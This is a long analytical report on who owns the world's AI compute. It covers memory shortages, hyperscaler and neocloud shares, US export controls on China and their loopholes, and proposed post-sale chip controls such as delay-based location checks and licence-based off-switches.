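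That same month, OpenAI announced letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for its Stargate data-centre project, under which the two companies would aim to produce up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. The number is better read as an ambition than as capacity that OpenAI had taken from others, because a letter of intent is not an order. Still, OpenAI was negotiating directly with memory makers even though it owned almost none of the chips it used, which shows how far up the supply chain a large AI company can go to secure supply.

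By March 2026, ordinary memory had become so expensive that it was about as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts, and sometimes more so, according to Chiam and colleagues. Memory makers no longer had a financial reason to convert more production to HBM unless AI companies paid more for it. The high price of ordinary memory was now limiting how much capacity HBM could take from other products, but it also hurt everyone who needed ordinary memory.

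SK Hynix profited greatly from the memory shortage. In the third quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of about 80%, according to figures in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Ganglani adds that makers of phones, PCs and game consoles were finding it harder to avoid price rises. Apple has raised MacBook and iPad prices, according to the Russian report *Компания TSMC рассматривает возможность выхода на рынок микросхем памяти для искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Higher memory prices also make it more expensive to put a capable AI machine in every home, even if its processor is easy to buy.

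Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% cut in consumer shipments would free enough factory space to supply only about 20–27% of 2026 demand for HBM, the memory used in AI chips. The DRAM released would equal nearly 80% of that demand in bits, but HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit. The researchers expected consumer shipments to fall by 10–15%, which would free even less.

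SK Hynix has committed much of its future output. In July 2026 it announced five-year supply contracts, according to Money Today (2026). UDN's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* reports that by October the company had signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. UDN also reports that SK Hynix's DRAM and HBM capacity is sold out until 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the "more than half" figure.

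At third-quarter prices, half of SK Hynix's yearly output is worth about $156 billion, so the average contract would cover about $11 billion of memory a year. Contract prices may be lower, but no co-operative buys on this scale. Most dispersed owners would not buy HBM directly anyway. They depend on Nvidia or AMD to secure it, and compete more directly for ordinary server memory.

SK Hynix now expects the shortage to last through 2030. A year earlier, it expected HBM supply to remain tight through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily. The new forecast may well be right, but SK Hynix gains when customers fear a long shortage and sign five-year contracts. Investors seem less sure, and Ganglani reports that the company's shares have fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak amid fears that AI spending will slow. If spending slows, buyers without long-term contracts could buy cheap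 chips while others remain committed to earlier purchases.

Large buyers can also respond to a shortage by creating new supply. According to *Компания TSMC рассматривает возможность выхода на рынок микросхем памяти для искусственного интеллекта*, TSMC plans to develop stacked DRAM at Nvidia's request, and Elon Musk is building a $55 billion factory to depend less on Micron. The article cites Bloomberg and Reuters, among other sources, for TSMC's plans, but neither TSMC nor Nvidia has commented on the details.

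### Who owns the chips now?

Hyperscalers had most of the world's compute when these shortages began, and they have since increased their share. The table gives approximate shares at the end of 2025, based on *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and estimates for individual companies, both from the research institute Epoch AI. The last row is the remainder.

| Owner | Share of world compute |
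|---|---:|
| Google | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 46% |
| Chinese companies, through official sales | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 4% |
| xAI | 3% |
| Everyone else | 17% |

The last group includes dozens of neoclouds, which may own most of the group's Nvidia chips, as well as companies such as Tesla. It also includes chips smuggled into China. Cities, universities and co-operatives therefore own much less than 17%, though nobody has a full breakdown.

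The hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71%. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a slightly different estimate, a rise from about 60% to two-thirds, so the increase is more certain than the exact level. As of late November 2026, the series ended with 2025, so it does not yet show how the 2026 wafer and memory shortages affected ownership.

This rise does not prove that suppliers favoured hyperscalers, because the figures cover chips received, not chips ordered. Suppose hyperscalers order 80 chips, everyone else orders 20, and the supplier has only 50. If it fills half of every order, hyperscalers receive 40 chips and the others 10, so hyperscalers get 80% of the supply without any special treatment. To detect favouritism, researchers would need to know what fraction of each group's orders suppliers filled and how long each group waited, and suppliers do not publish this.

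Hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Google also designs its own chips, called TPUs, which Nvidia does not allocate. They provide almost 4 million of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents Google owns.

The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales also changed less than the ownership figures might suggest. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the five companies provided about 53% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, more than 55% for much of 2025 and 53% again in the quarter that ended in January 2026. The rise in their share of world compute therefore probably came more from chips they designed themselves than from preferential treatment by Nvidia. TSMC's allocation of wafers may still have mattered, because every wafer it used for TPUs was unavailable for Nvidia chips.

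### Do smaller cloud companies count as dispersed owners?

Nvidia has good reasons to want many customers. More than half of its data-centre revenue comes from five companies, including Google and Amazon, which make competing chips. If Nvidia sold only to hyperscalers, each could demand lower prices or threaten to use more of its own chips. Sales to other buyers weaken that threat. Nvidia said that customers other than hyperscalers led its data-centre growth in the quarter ending in January 2026.

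Although CoreWeave is smaller than the hyperscalers, it had about 44,000 H100s at the end of 2023, close to 3% of the world's H100-equivalents at the time, not counting its older chips. Epoch AI estimates that two years later it had about 852,000 H100-equivalents, just over 4% of a much larger total. CoreWeave had placed a $100 million order for H100s in summer 2022, before the release of ChatGPT set off the rush to buy them. Committing early seems to have helped CoreWeave as much as it helps hyperscalers.

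Nvidia also gave CoreWeave financial support. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed an agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion, that requires Nvidia to buy any computing capacity CoreWeave cannot sell to others. The agreement runs until April 2032. A guarantee like this makes it easier to borrow money for chips. It also makes CoreWeave more dependent on its main supplier, which could weaken its position in any dispute with Nvidia.

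Neoclouds make a monopoly harder because they own their machines and can choose their customers. But the largest companies rent many of those machines. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft gets some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it out again, and Meta has a contract with CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and owned very few of them. CoreWeave is one of OpenAI's providers. If Microsoft rents all of a neocloud's chips for five years, Epoch's data lists the neocloud as the owner, but Microsoft decides how to use the chips.

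A neocloud could still switch off Microsoft's machines in a dispute, as the kill-switch argument requires. But it would break its contract and lose the income it needs to repay its debts. Companies sometimes pledge AI clusters as security for loans, so a neocloud that stopped repaying could lose its chips to a lender, who might sell them to a hyperscaler.

The neocloud market is also concentrated. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. Nvidia earned 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from national projects it calls "sovereign AI". These projects spread chips across more countries but don't give citizens control of the chips. Epoch finds that companies usually own the projects, even when governments promote them.

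## What happened when governments cut China off?

The controls on China are the largest attempt to deny a buyer advanced chips. The first measures, in 2019, targeted Huawei and ASML's EUV machines, and since October 2022 the United States has also restricted sales of leading accelerators to Chinese companies. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies held only about 5% of the world's compute, yet their best AI models were just months behind American ones. Gaps in the controls helped them, as did engineers, factories and money on a scale that no city or co-operative could match.

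### From Huawei to the H200

The controls began with one company and spread to a whole country, with several reversals along the way.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | The United States puts Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and chips, on its Entity List |
| 2019 | The Dutch government, under American pressure, withholds the licence ASML needs to ship an EUV machine to China |
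| 2020 | The United States extends its rules to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei, and TSMC stops supplying the company |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of leading accelerators and advanced chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | It adds the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits |
| December 2024 | It restricts sales of HBM |
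| April 2025 | It halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to review H200 applications case by case |

The 2022 rules were much looser than a ban. Nvidia could still sell China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 they replaced but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Epoch AI reports that China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales while Nvidia could sell these two chips there.

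The H20 was a much bigger step down. It scores 2,368 on the performance measure that US rules use, compared with about 16,000 for an H100, or about 0.15 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 an H20 sold for about $12,000 and an H100 or H200 for about $28,000, so a Chinese buyer got about a third as much rated compute per dollar. China provided roughly 13% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue at the time, but at these prices it would have received only about 5% of the rated compute Nvidia sold. However, the H20's fast memory made it better at running models than its rating suggests.

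The US government changes its chip export rules so often that the effect of any single rule is hard to measure. The H20 ban, for example, lasted only about three months (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

### Where H200 sales stood in November 2026

By late November 2026, the United States still allowed H200 sales to China, but Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and Beijing had not approved large imports.

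Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions attached to the American permission. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers for domestic use. The rule therefore gave Chinese buyers lower priority by law, whatever they were willing to pay. Chips also had to undergo independent tests in the United States, and eligible H200s faced a 25% tariff when they entered the country.

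Licensing further reduced the number of chips China could buy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of the government's records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to China, and the government approved 879,000, or 26%, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Tencent got approval for all 150,000 chips it requested, while Alibaba got approval for 75,000 of about 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

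None of the approved chips had reached a customer by May, and in July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had gone to mainland China and Hong Kong, as reported by Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Sales then picked up. Licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was only about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

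On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company no longer shipped these chips to China, but gave no reason. Three days later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he did not expect American policy to change, according to International Business Times Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

Beijing was also withholding approval for chip imports, because it wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* said about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong until they were allowed into the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

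The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices of $22,000–30,000 a chip, the stockpile would be worth $13–18 billion, while $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000–110,000 chips. Nvidia may not have booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the sources may have overestimated it. If the sources are right, Beijing was keeping out more rated compute than Huawei produced in all of 2025.

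### How much compute did China end up with?

Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 leaves out smuggled chips. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, published by the US policy institute IAPS, puts China's share of AI supercomputing capacity at 15% and the American share at 75%. Those percentages describe where known clusters are located, and the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the 5% figure is the better guide to ownership.

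Smuggling would raise China's share only slightly. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even 300,000 H100s would add 1.5 percentage points to its share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Domestic production is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend accelerators added 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 (90% interval: 130,000–240,000) and 530,000 in 2025 (450,000–620,000). The 2025 total is about 800,000 chips. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, which would fall far below Epoch's interval.

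The difference may arise because the department counted only chips made entirely in China. Huawei relied on processor dies from TSMC and on imported HBM until the United States tightened the relevant controls. If that explains the difference, about three-quarters of Huawei's 2025 output depended on foreign parts, and the company could keep up that rate after its stocks ran out only if Chinese factories made replacement parts.

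Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, sold about 110,000 of its main accelerators in 2025, up from 25,000 the year before. Each has roughly a quarter of the computing power of an H100. Together, Huawei and Cambricon supplied about 745,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, or 4% of the computing power chipmakers added worldwide. Their combined output tripled in 2025, growing slightly faster than world deliveries.

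Huawei estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that the company gave no sales figures. The claim is plausible partly because Nvidia has sold so few of its better chips there. Huawei also says it has no plans for large exports because it cannot meet Chinese demand. So for now, dispersed owners of AI compute could not count on buying from Huawei if American suppliers refused them.

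### How did Chinese companies adapt?

Chinese companies bought chips that the export rules still allowed. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of one such chip, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, which is less powerful than the H200. CNA puts the combined list price at more than $35 billion, about 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the autumn quarter. Nvidia may not fill all of these orders.

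Chinese companies also stockpiled chips and chipmaking machines. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies and foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) let it keep producing accelerators after new supplies became harder to get. Chipmakers bought older lithography machines that the rules still permitted, and China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2024. A lithography machine can print wafers for many years if its owner can get parts and servicing, whereas Huawei uses up its dies as it makes accelerators.

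Other companies turned to smugglers and intermediaries, at a high price. The table compares what buyers paid for each H100-equivalent of rated compute.

| Chip | Price per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 or H200 outside China, 2025 | $25,600 | 1.0 | $26,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590, 2025 | $8,500 | 0.26 | $33,000 |
| Nvidia H20, 2025 | $11,400 | 0.15 | $76,000 |
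| H200 on China's unofficial market, October 2026 | $112,500 | 1.0 | $112,500 |

The first three prices are Epoch AI's estimates. The last is an eighth of the price CNA reports for a server with eight H200s, so it includes the rest of the server. H100 servers outside China have cost about $35,000 per chip, roughly a third of the unofficial price. A buyer relying on this market would get about a third as much compute for the same money.

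The Cambricon chip looks surprisingly cheap, but its rating doesn't measure how well it runs existing software or works in a large cluster. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported in September 2026 that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still trained their models on Nvidia chips and used domestic chips mainly to run them.

A Chinese developer could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy for use in Shanghai, because renting did not require importing anything. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover a company that sold computing capacity without sending the customer any hardware, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

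In November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a company based in China, or in another country on the same restricted list, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H100s' worth, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule came four years after the first controls on accelerators, and its effects do not yet show in the figures above.

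Enforcement has also been uneven. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has come under scrutiny for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Bessent said four government agencies had wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not done so.

Better software made up for some of the missing hardware. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that matched the original GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, according to IAPS. Some commentators, including John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, concluded that scarcity had pushed Chinese companies to innovate and might leave them stronger. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips. The huge order for RTX cards supports this.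 DeepSeek also trained V3 on H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023, so the model shows what a skilled team can do with good, slightly outdated chips.

### Can China make advanced chips without EUV?

China can make fairly advanced processors without EUV machines, but slowly and at high cost. Its largest foundry, SMIC, uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. A single DUV exposure cannot print the finest lines, so SMIC splits each such layer's pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another. Every extra pass takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, or the chips on that part of the wafer may fail.

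SMIC has gone further with this method than many people expected. When TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, Huawei's Kirin chips largely disappeared from new phones. They returned in August 2023, made by SMIC on a 7 nm process. Huawei has since shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips, according to company figures in *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. In December 2025 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that SMIC's newest process was denser than its 7 nm one but still behind the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung. TSMC began volume production at 5 nm in 2020.

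Huawei says that a new chip structure, LogicFolding, has made its Kirin 9050 series 53.5% denser. An accelerator die is much larger than a phone chip, so a single defect is more likely to ruin it. Success with phone chips therefore doesn't guarantee that SMIC can make accelerators in the same volume.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype earlier that year. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. The Chinese team has the advantage of knowing that the design works, but it still has to match optics that only Carl Zeiss has made well enough for production.

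Memory may limit China's accelerators sooner than lithography does. No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, had 9.5% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and its three factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. But ordinary DRAM doesn't need the stacking and vertical connections that make HBM difficult. CXMT has reportedly begun trial production of HBM3E, one generation behind the newest type. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not disclose who makes it.

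Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, blaming a component shortage. The increase is consistent with a memory shortage, although Huawei did not name the components.

Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It says it has deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", groups of tightly linked Ascend 910C chips (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). It plans a new chip generation every year until 2029. But using more chips for the same work also takes more memory and electricity, so this approach cannot get around an HBM shortage.

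### How far behind are Chinese models?

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The estimate uses an index that combines results from many tests. Open-weight models have a similar lag on cyber tasks. That comparison does not sort models by country, but many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

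A seven-month gap seems small for a country with 5% of the world's compute. One reason is that training one model takes only a small part of the world's chips. China's 5% share of 20 million H100-equivalents is a million, enough for several large training clusters. China could concentrate much of its compute in a few companies, which could also learn from what American laboratories published.

This would be much harder for dispersed owners who together held the same 5%. If a thousand cities split a million H100-equivalents evenly, each would have 1,000, too few to train a frontier model alone. They would have to connect their machines or agree on where to put them, and this pooling would make their compute less dispersed.

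The gap also understates what China lost. A company trains a model once, but it needs compute every day to run that model for hundreds of millions of people. A country can be only seven months behind in its best model and still lack the compute to offer it to everyone who wants it. Huawei's shortages and the prices on the unofficial market suggest that Chinese companies have had this problem.

### Could a city or a co-operative do the same?

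Nobody knows how much compute China would have had without the controls. American companies were investing far more in data centres anyway, and IAPS attributes the gap between countries largely to the enormous cost of leading clusters, as well as to the controls. Beijing also kept out more chips with its own import limits. Both facts make the controls look more effective than they were. The loopholes and reversals make them look less effective, because a buyer facing a complete ban from the start would probably have done worse than China.

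China's survival is weak evidence that small owners of compute would survive being cut off. Huawei waited about three years for SMIC to replace TSMC, and it had state support, thousands of engineers and revenue from other products. If an owner of accelerators got no new ones for three years while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, its share would fall to about 6% of its original level. A city that began with 1% of the world's compute would end up with about 0.06%, and it would have no foundry working on replacement chips.

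China could also offer its own chipmakers a large market. In 2024, one customer, widely believed to be ByteDance, provided 79% of Cambricon's revenue. Epoch AI found that after the United States banned the H20 in 2025, Cambricon's revenue grew more than fivefold and four new large buyers joined its top five customers. The ban gave a weaker supplier the customers it needed to grow. A ban on scattered small owners would create much less demand for any one rival chipmaker, unless the owners combined their orders.

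Chinese companies had another advantage that dispersed owners might lack, because the government cutting them off was a foreign one. American law had limited reach inside China, and Beijing had no reason to enforce it. But dispersal is partly meant to protect people from their own rulers. A government that wanted to keep chips from one of its own cities could search data centres, prosecute smugglers and block payments for compute rented abroad.

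Small owners could probably keep some access to AI under controls like these. A city that only wants to run a few models needs dozens of chips, and small quantities have reached China throughout the controls. Even at unofficial prices, an eight-chip server costs about $900,000, which many cities could afford. Under the new limit on rented compute, a Chinese customer can also still use up to about 750 H100s in a foreign data centre. Keeping a large share of the world's compute would be much harder. To hold 10% at the end of 2025, dispersed owners would have needed 2 million H100-equivalents, several times as many as smuggling would supply in a year, even by the higher estimates.

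Small owners can also lose access because of controls that target someone else. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because Washington fears that buyers there will pass them on, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also repeals the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. US-headquartered companies are exempt from the new licence requirement if they report on their chips. A Brazilian co-operative that could have ordered accelerators without a licence in October would now need one, but an American cloud company building a data centre in the same city would not if it met the reporting condition.

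## Can chips be restricted after they are sold?

Nvidia can withdraw support from chips it has already sold, and it now requires some foreign cloud companies to let it check where their chips are. There is no public evidence that it can switch off a customer's chip. Designs exist for chips that stop working without a renewed licence, but they would require new hardware. For now, if a supplier withdrew support, owners would lose the use of their machines gradually, as the hardware broke down and the software became outdated.

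### What happens if a supplier withdraws support?

An accelerator needs a driver and firmware from its manufacturer. The driver lets the server's operating system send work to the chip, and the firmware is more basic software stored on the accelerator itself. Once installed, both normally keep running without the manufacturer's permission.

| What the supplier withdraws | Effect in the first days | Later effect |
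|---|---|---|
| Driver updates | None | Over several years, new AI programs stop working with the old driver |
| Firmware updates | None | Faults stay unfixed, because nobody else can issue approved firmware |
| Licensed software | Some products slow down or stop within a day | The rest stop when their licences run out, unless the owner finds free substitutes |
| Security updates | None | The risk of a break-in grows each time someone finds a new flaw |
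| Spare parts and repair | None, until something breaks | The number of working chips falls by up to several per cent a year |

The V100 shows how slowly a chip loses its usefulness without new drivers. Nvidia began selling it in 2017 and dropped it from new versions of CUDA, its programming software, in 2025. V100s still run on older versions, but their owners must keep other programs old enough to match. The owner of a newer chip who was cut off from updates in 2026 would face this problem much earlier in the chip's life, though the chip would still work.

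Firmware is harder to replace than a driver. The H100 has keys built into it at manufacture and checks at startup that its firmware carries a valid signature (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Volunteers could write a substitute driver, but the chip would reject any firmware they wrote.

Licensed software can fail fastest. Nvidia's program for dividing one GPU among several virtual machines restricts performance within a day if it can't get a licence, though a university that gives each job a whole GPU doesn't need the program. Licence terms can also restrict owners without stopping any machine. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its gaming-card drivers to forbid most uses in data centres, which made it legally risky to build a cheap cluster from gaming cards.

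Repairs matter more as chips age. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs or GPU memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault each year, if each fault hit a different chip. If every fault were permanent and the owner could not replace any chips, 75% would still work after three years and 62% after five. Many faults clear after a restart, so the real losses would be smaller.

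Nvidia already refuses to service or support smuggled systems, according to its statement to Tom's Hardware in *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. But by mid-2025 about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, and one told Reuters that it fixed up to 500 a month. These companies had a large local market and broken chips to strip for parts. A co-operative with a hundred accelerators would have neither advantage unless it shared a repair shop with other owners.

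### How can a signal's delay show where a chip is?

A seller or government can check whether a chip has moved by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 km between server and chip:

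maximum distance in km = 150 × delay in milliseconds

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur buys accelerators, and a server in Singapore sends one of them a message and receives a signed answer 5 milliseconds later. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the chip must be within 750 km of Singapore, which is consistent with Kuala Lumpur, about 315 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. In practice it would take longer, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre and cables don't run in straight lines. Secretly forwarding the message through a computer in Kuala Lumpur wouldn't avoid the delay, because the message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

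A fast answer proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may only reflect network congestion, since ten milliseconds of congestion look the same as an extra 1,500 km. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest answer, but a chip in a town with a poor connection might still fail without having been moved. The method also depends on the key staying secret, because someone who copied it could answer from another place.

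Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, however, argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location checks would be unreliable at scale and could create security weaknesses.

Two data centres in the same city would show almost identical delays, so delay alone would not help anyone identify a small owner. But the signature also identifies the chip, so anyone with both the test results and the sales records could tell which co-operative owned it.

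### From optional software to a condition of supply

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that uses signal delays to locate chips. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that customers could choose whether to install it and that Nvidia's servers could not send commands back to the chips. Nvidia said the software could not change how a GPU operates.

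The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, is free and runs on Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and newer ones. According to Nvidia, a small program on each server reports temperature, power use, faults and configuration to Nvidia's cloud service. Anyone can read the program's source code to see what it collects. On Blackwell and Rubin chips, the software also performs attestation, in which the chip signs a description of its firmware and Nvidia compares this with the version it expects.

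On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. US export officials could use it to verify the identity and location of chips during inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment in person after delivery. It has not said what will happen to companies that refuse. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

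Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. That was about 0.5% of the world's AI chips, if there were about 20 million in August 2026, as Satariano and colleagues estimated. The requirement doesn't apply to a city that runs its own servers for its own use, but a foreign co-operative that rents out spare capacity might count as a neocloud.

Software that only reads data can still give a supplier power over a chip's owner. If Nvidia learns that a customer has moved its chips or stopped reporting, it can refuse to sell that customer the next generation. The threat works because owners must keep buying chips to maintain their share of compute.

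### What would the US Chip Security Act require?

Congress was close to making location checks a legal requirement in early December 2026. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) described the first plan in May 2025. The original bill, US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before their export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It required only techniques feasible when the law took effect, which would have ruled out most hardware locks.

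The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also order a study of further safeguards against misuse and theft, so more requirements might follow the location checks.

By November the Senate had put the Act into its annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that support for new chip controls grew that month after a scandal linking Nvidia's chief executive to Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the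 Act in the final defence bill, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Eastland says the Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. This requirement is looser than the one in the 2025 text, and Fleet Intelligence might satisfy it. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

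The 2025 text's wording on transfers within a foreign country could affect second-hand chips. If a Brazilian co-operative bought used H100s from a Brazilian company, the chips might need location verification before the sale, even if they had entered Brazil years earlier without it. The requirement would not apply to an owner who kept its old chips, or to one who bought and used them entirely within the United States.

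### Chips that need a licence to run

Location checks tell a government where a chip is. To stop the chip, the government would need some control inside it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes one made of thousands of small "security blocks", each with charge of some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition or directing data. The process has four steps:

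1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs the number with a private key. The result is a licence valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each operation uses up part of it, and the block stops working again when nothing is left.

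Petrie chose licences that expire because a command to stop would never reach a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The chip needs only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so taking the chip apart would not reveal how to make licences.

The number of blocks is the main defence. An owner would have to disable most of the thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

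The main weakness is the private key, which is held outside the chip. A thief who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were lost, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests secure backups, separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together.

Such a lock would also make honest owners more vulnerable to accidents and to a hostile authoriser. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that chips could keep working through a network failure. But in the main design, a power cut would reset every chip's allowance to zero, so a hospital would need new licences before its chips could restart. A hostile authoriser could stop the hospital's chips within days by withholding new licences, whereas they would keep working for years if Nvidia only stopped updating its drivers.

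Ansari describes a milder version, from a report by the research organisation RAND, that would cut a chip's performance by 99% when its licence expired. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock later, so the commercial idea is not new.

### How ready are these controls?

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" controls have a working prototype or product. "Near-term" controls need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. The table gives the ratings that matter most for chips that have already been sold.

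| Control | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | Near-term |
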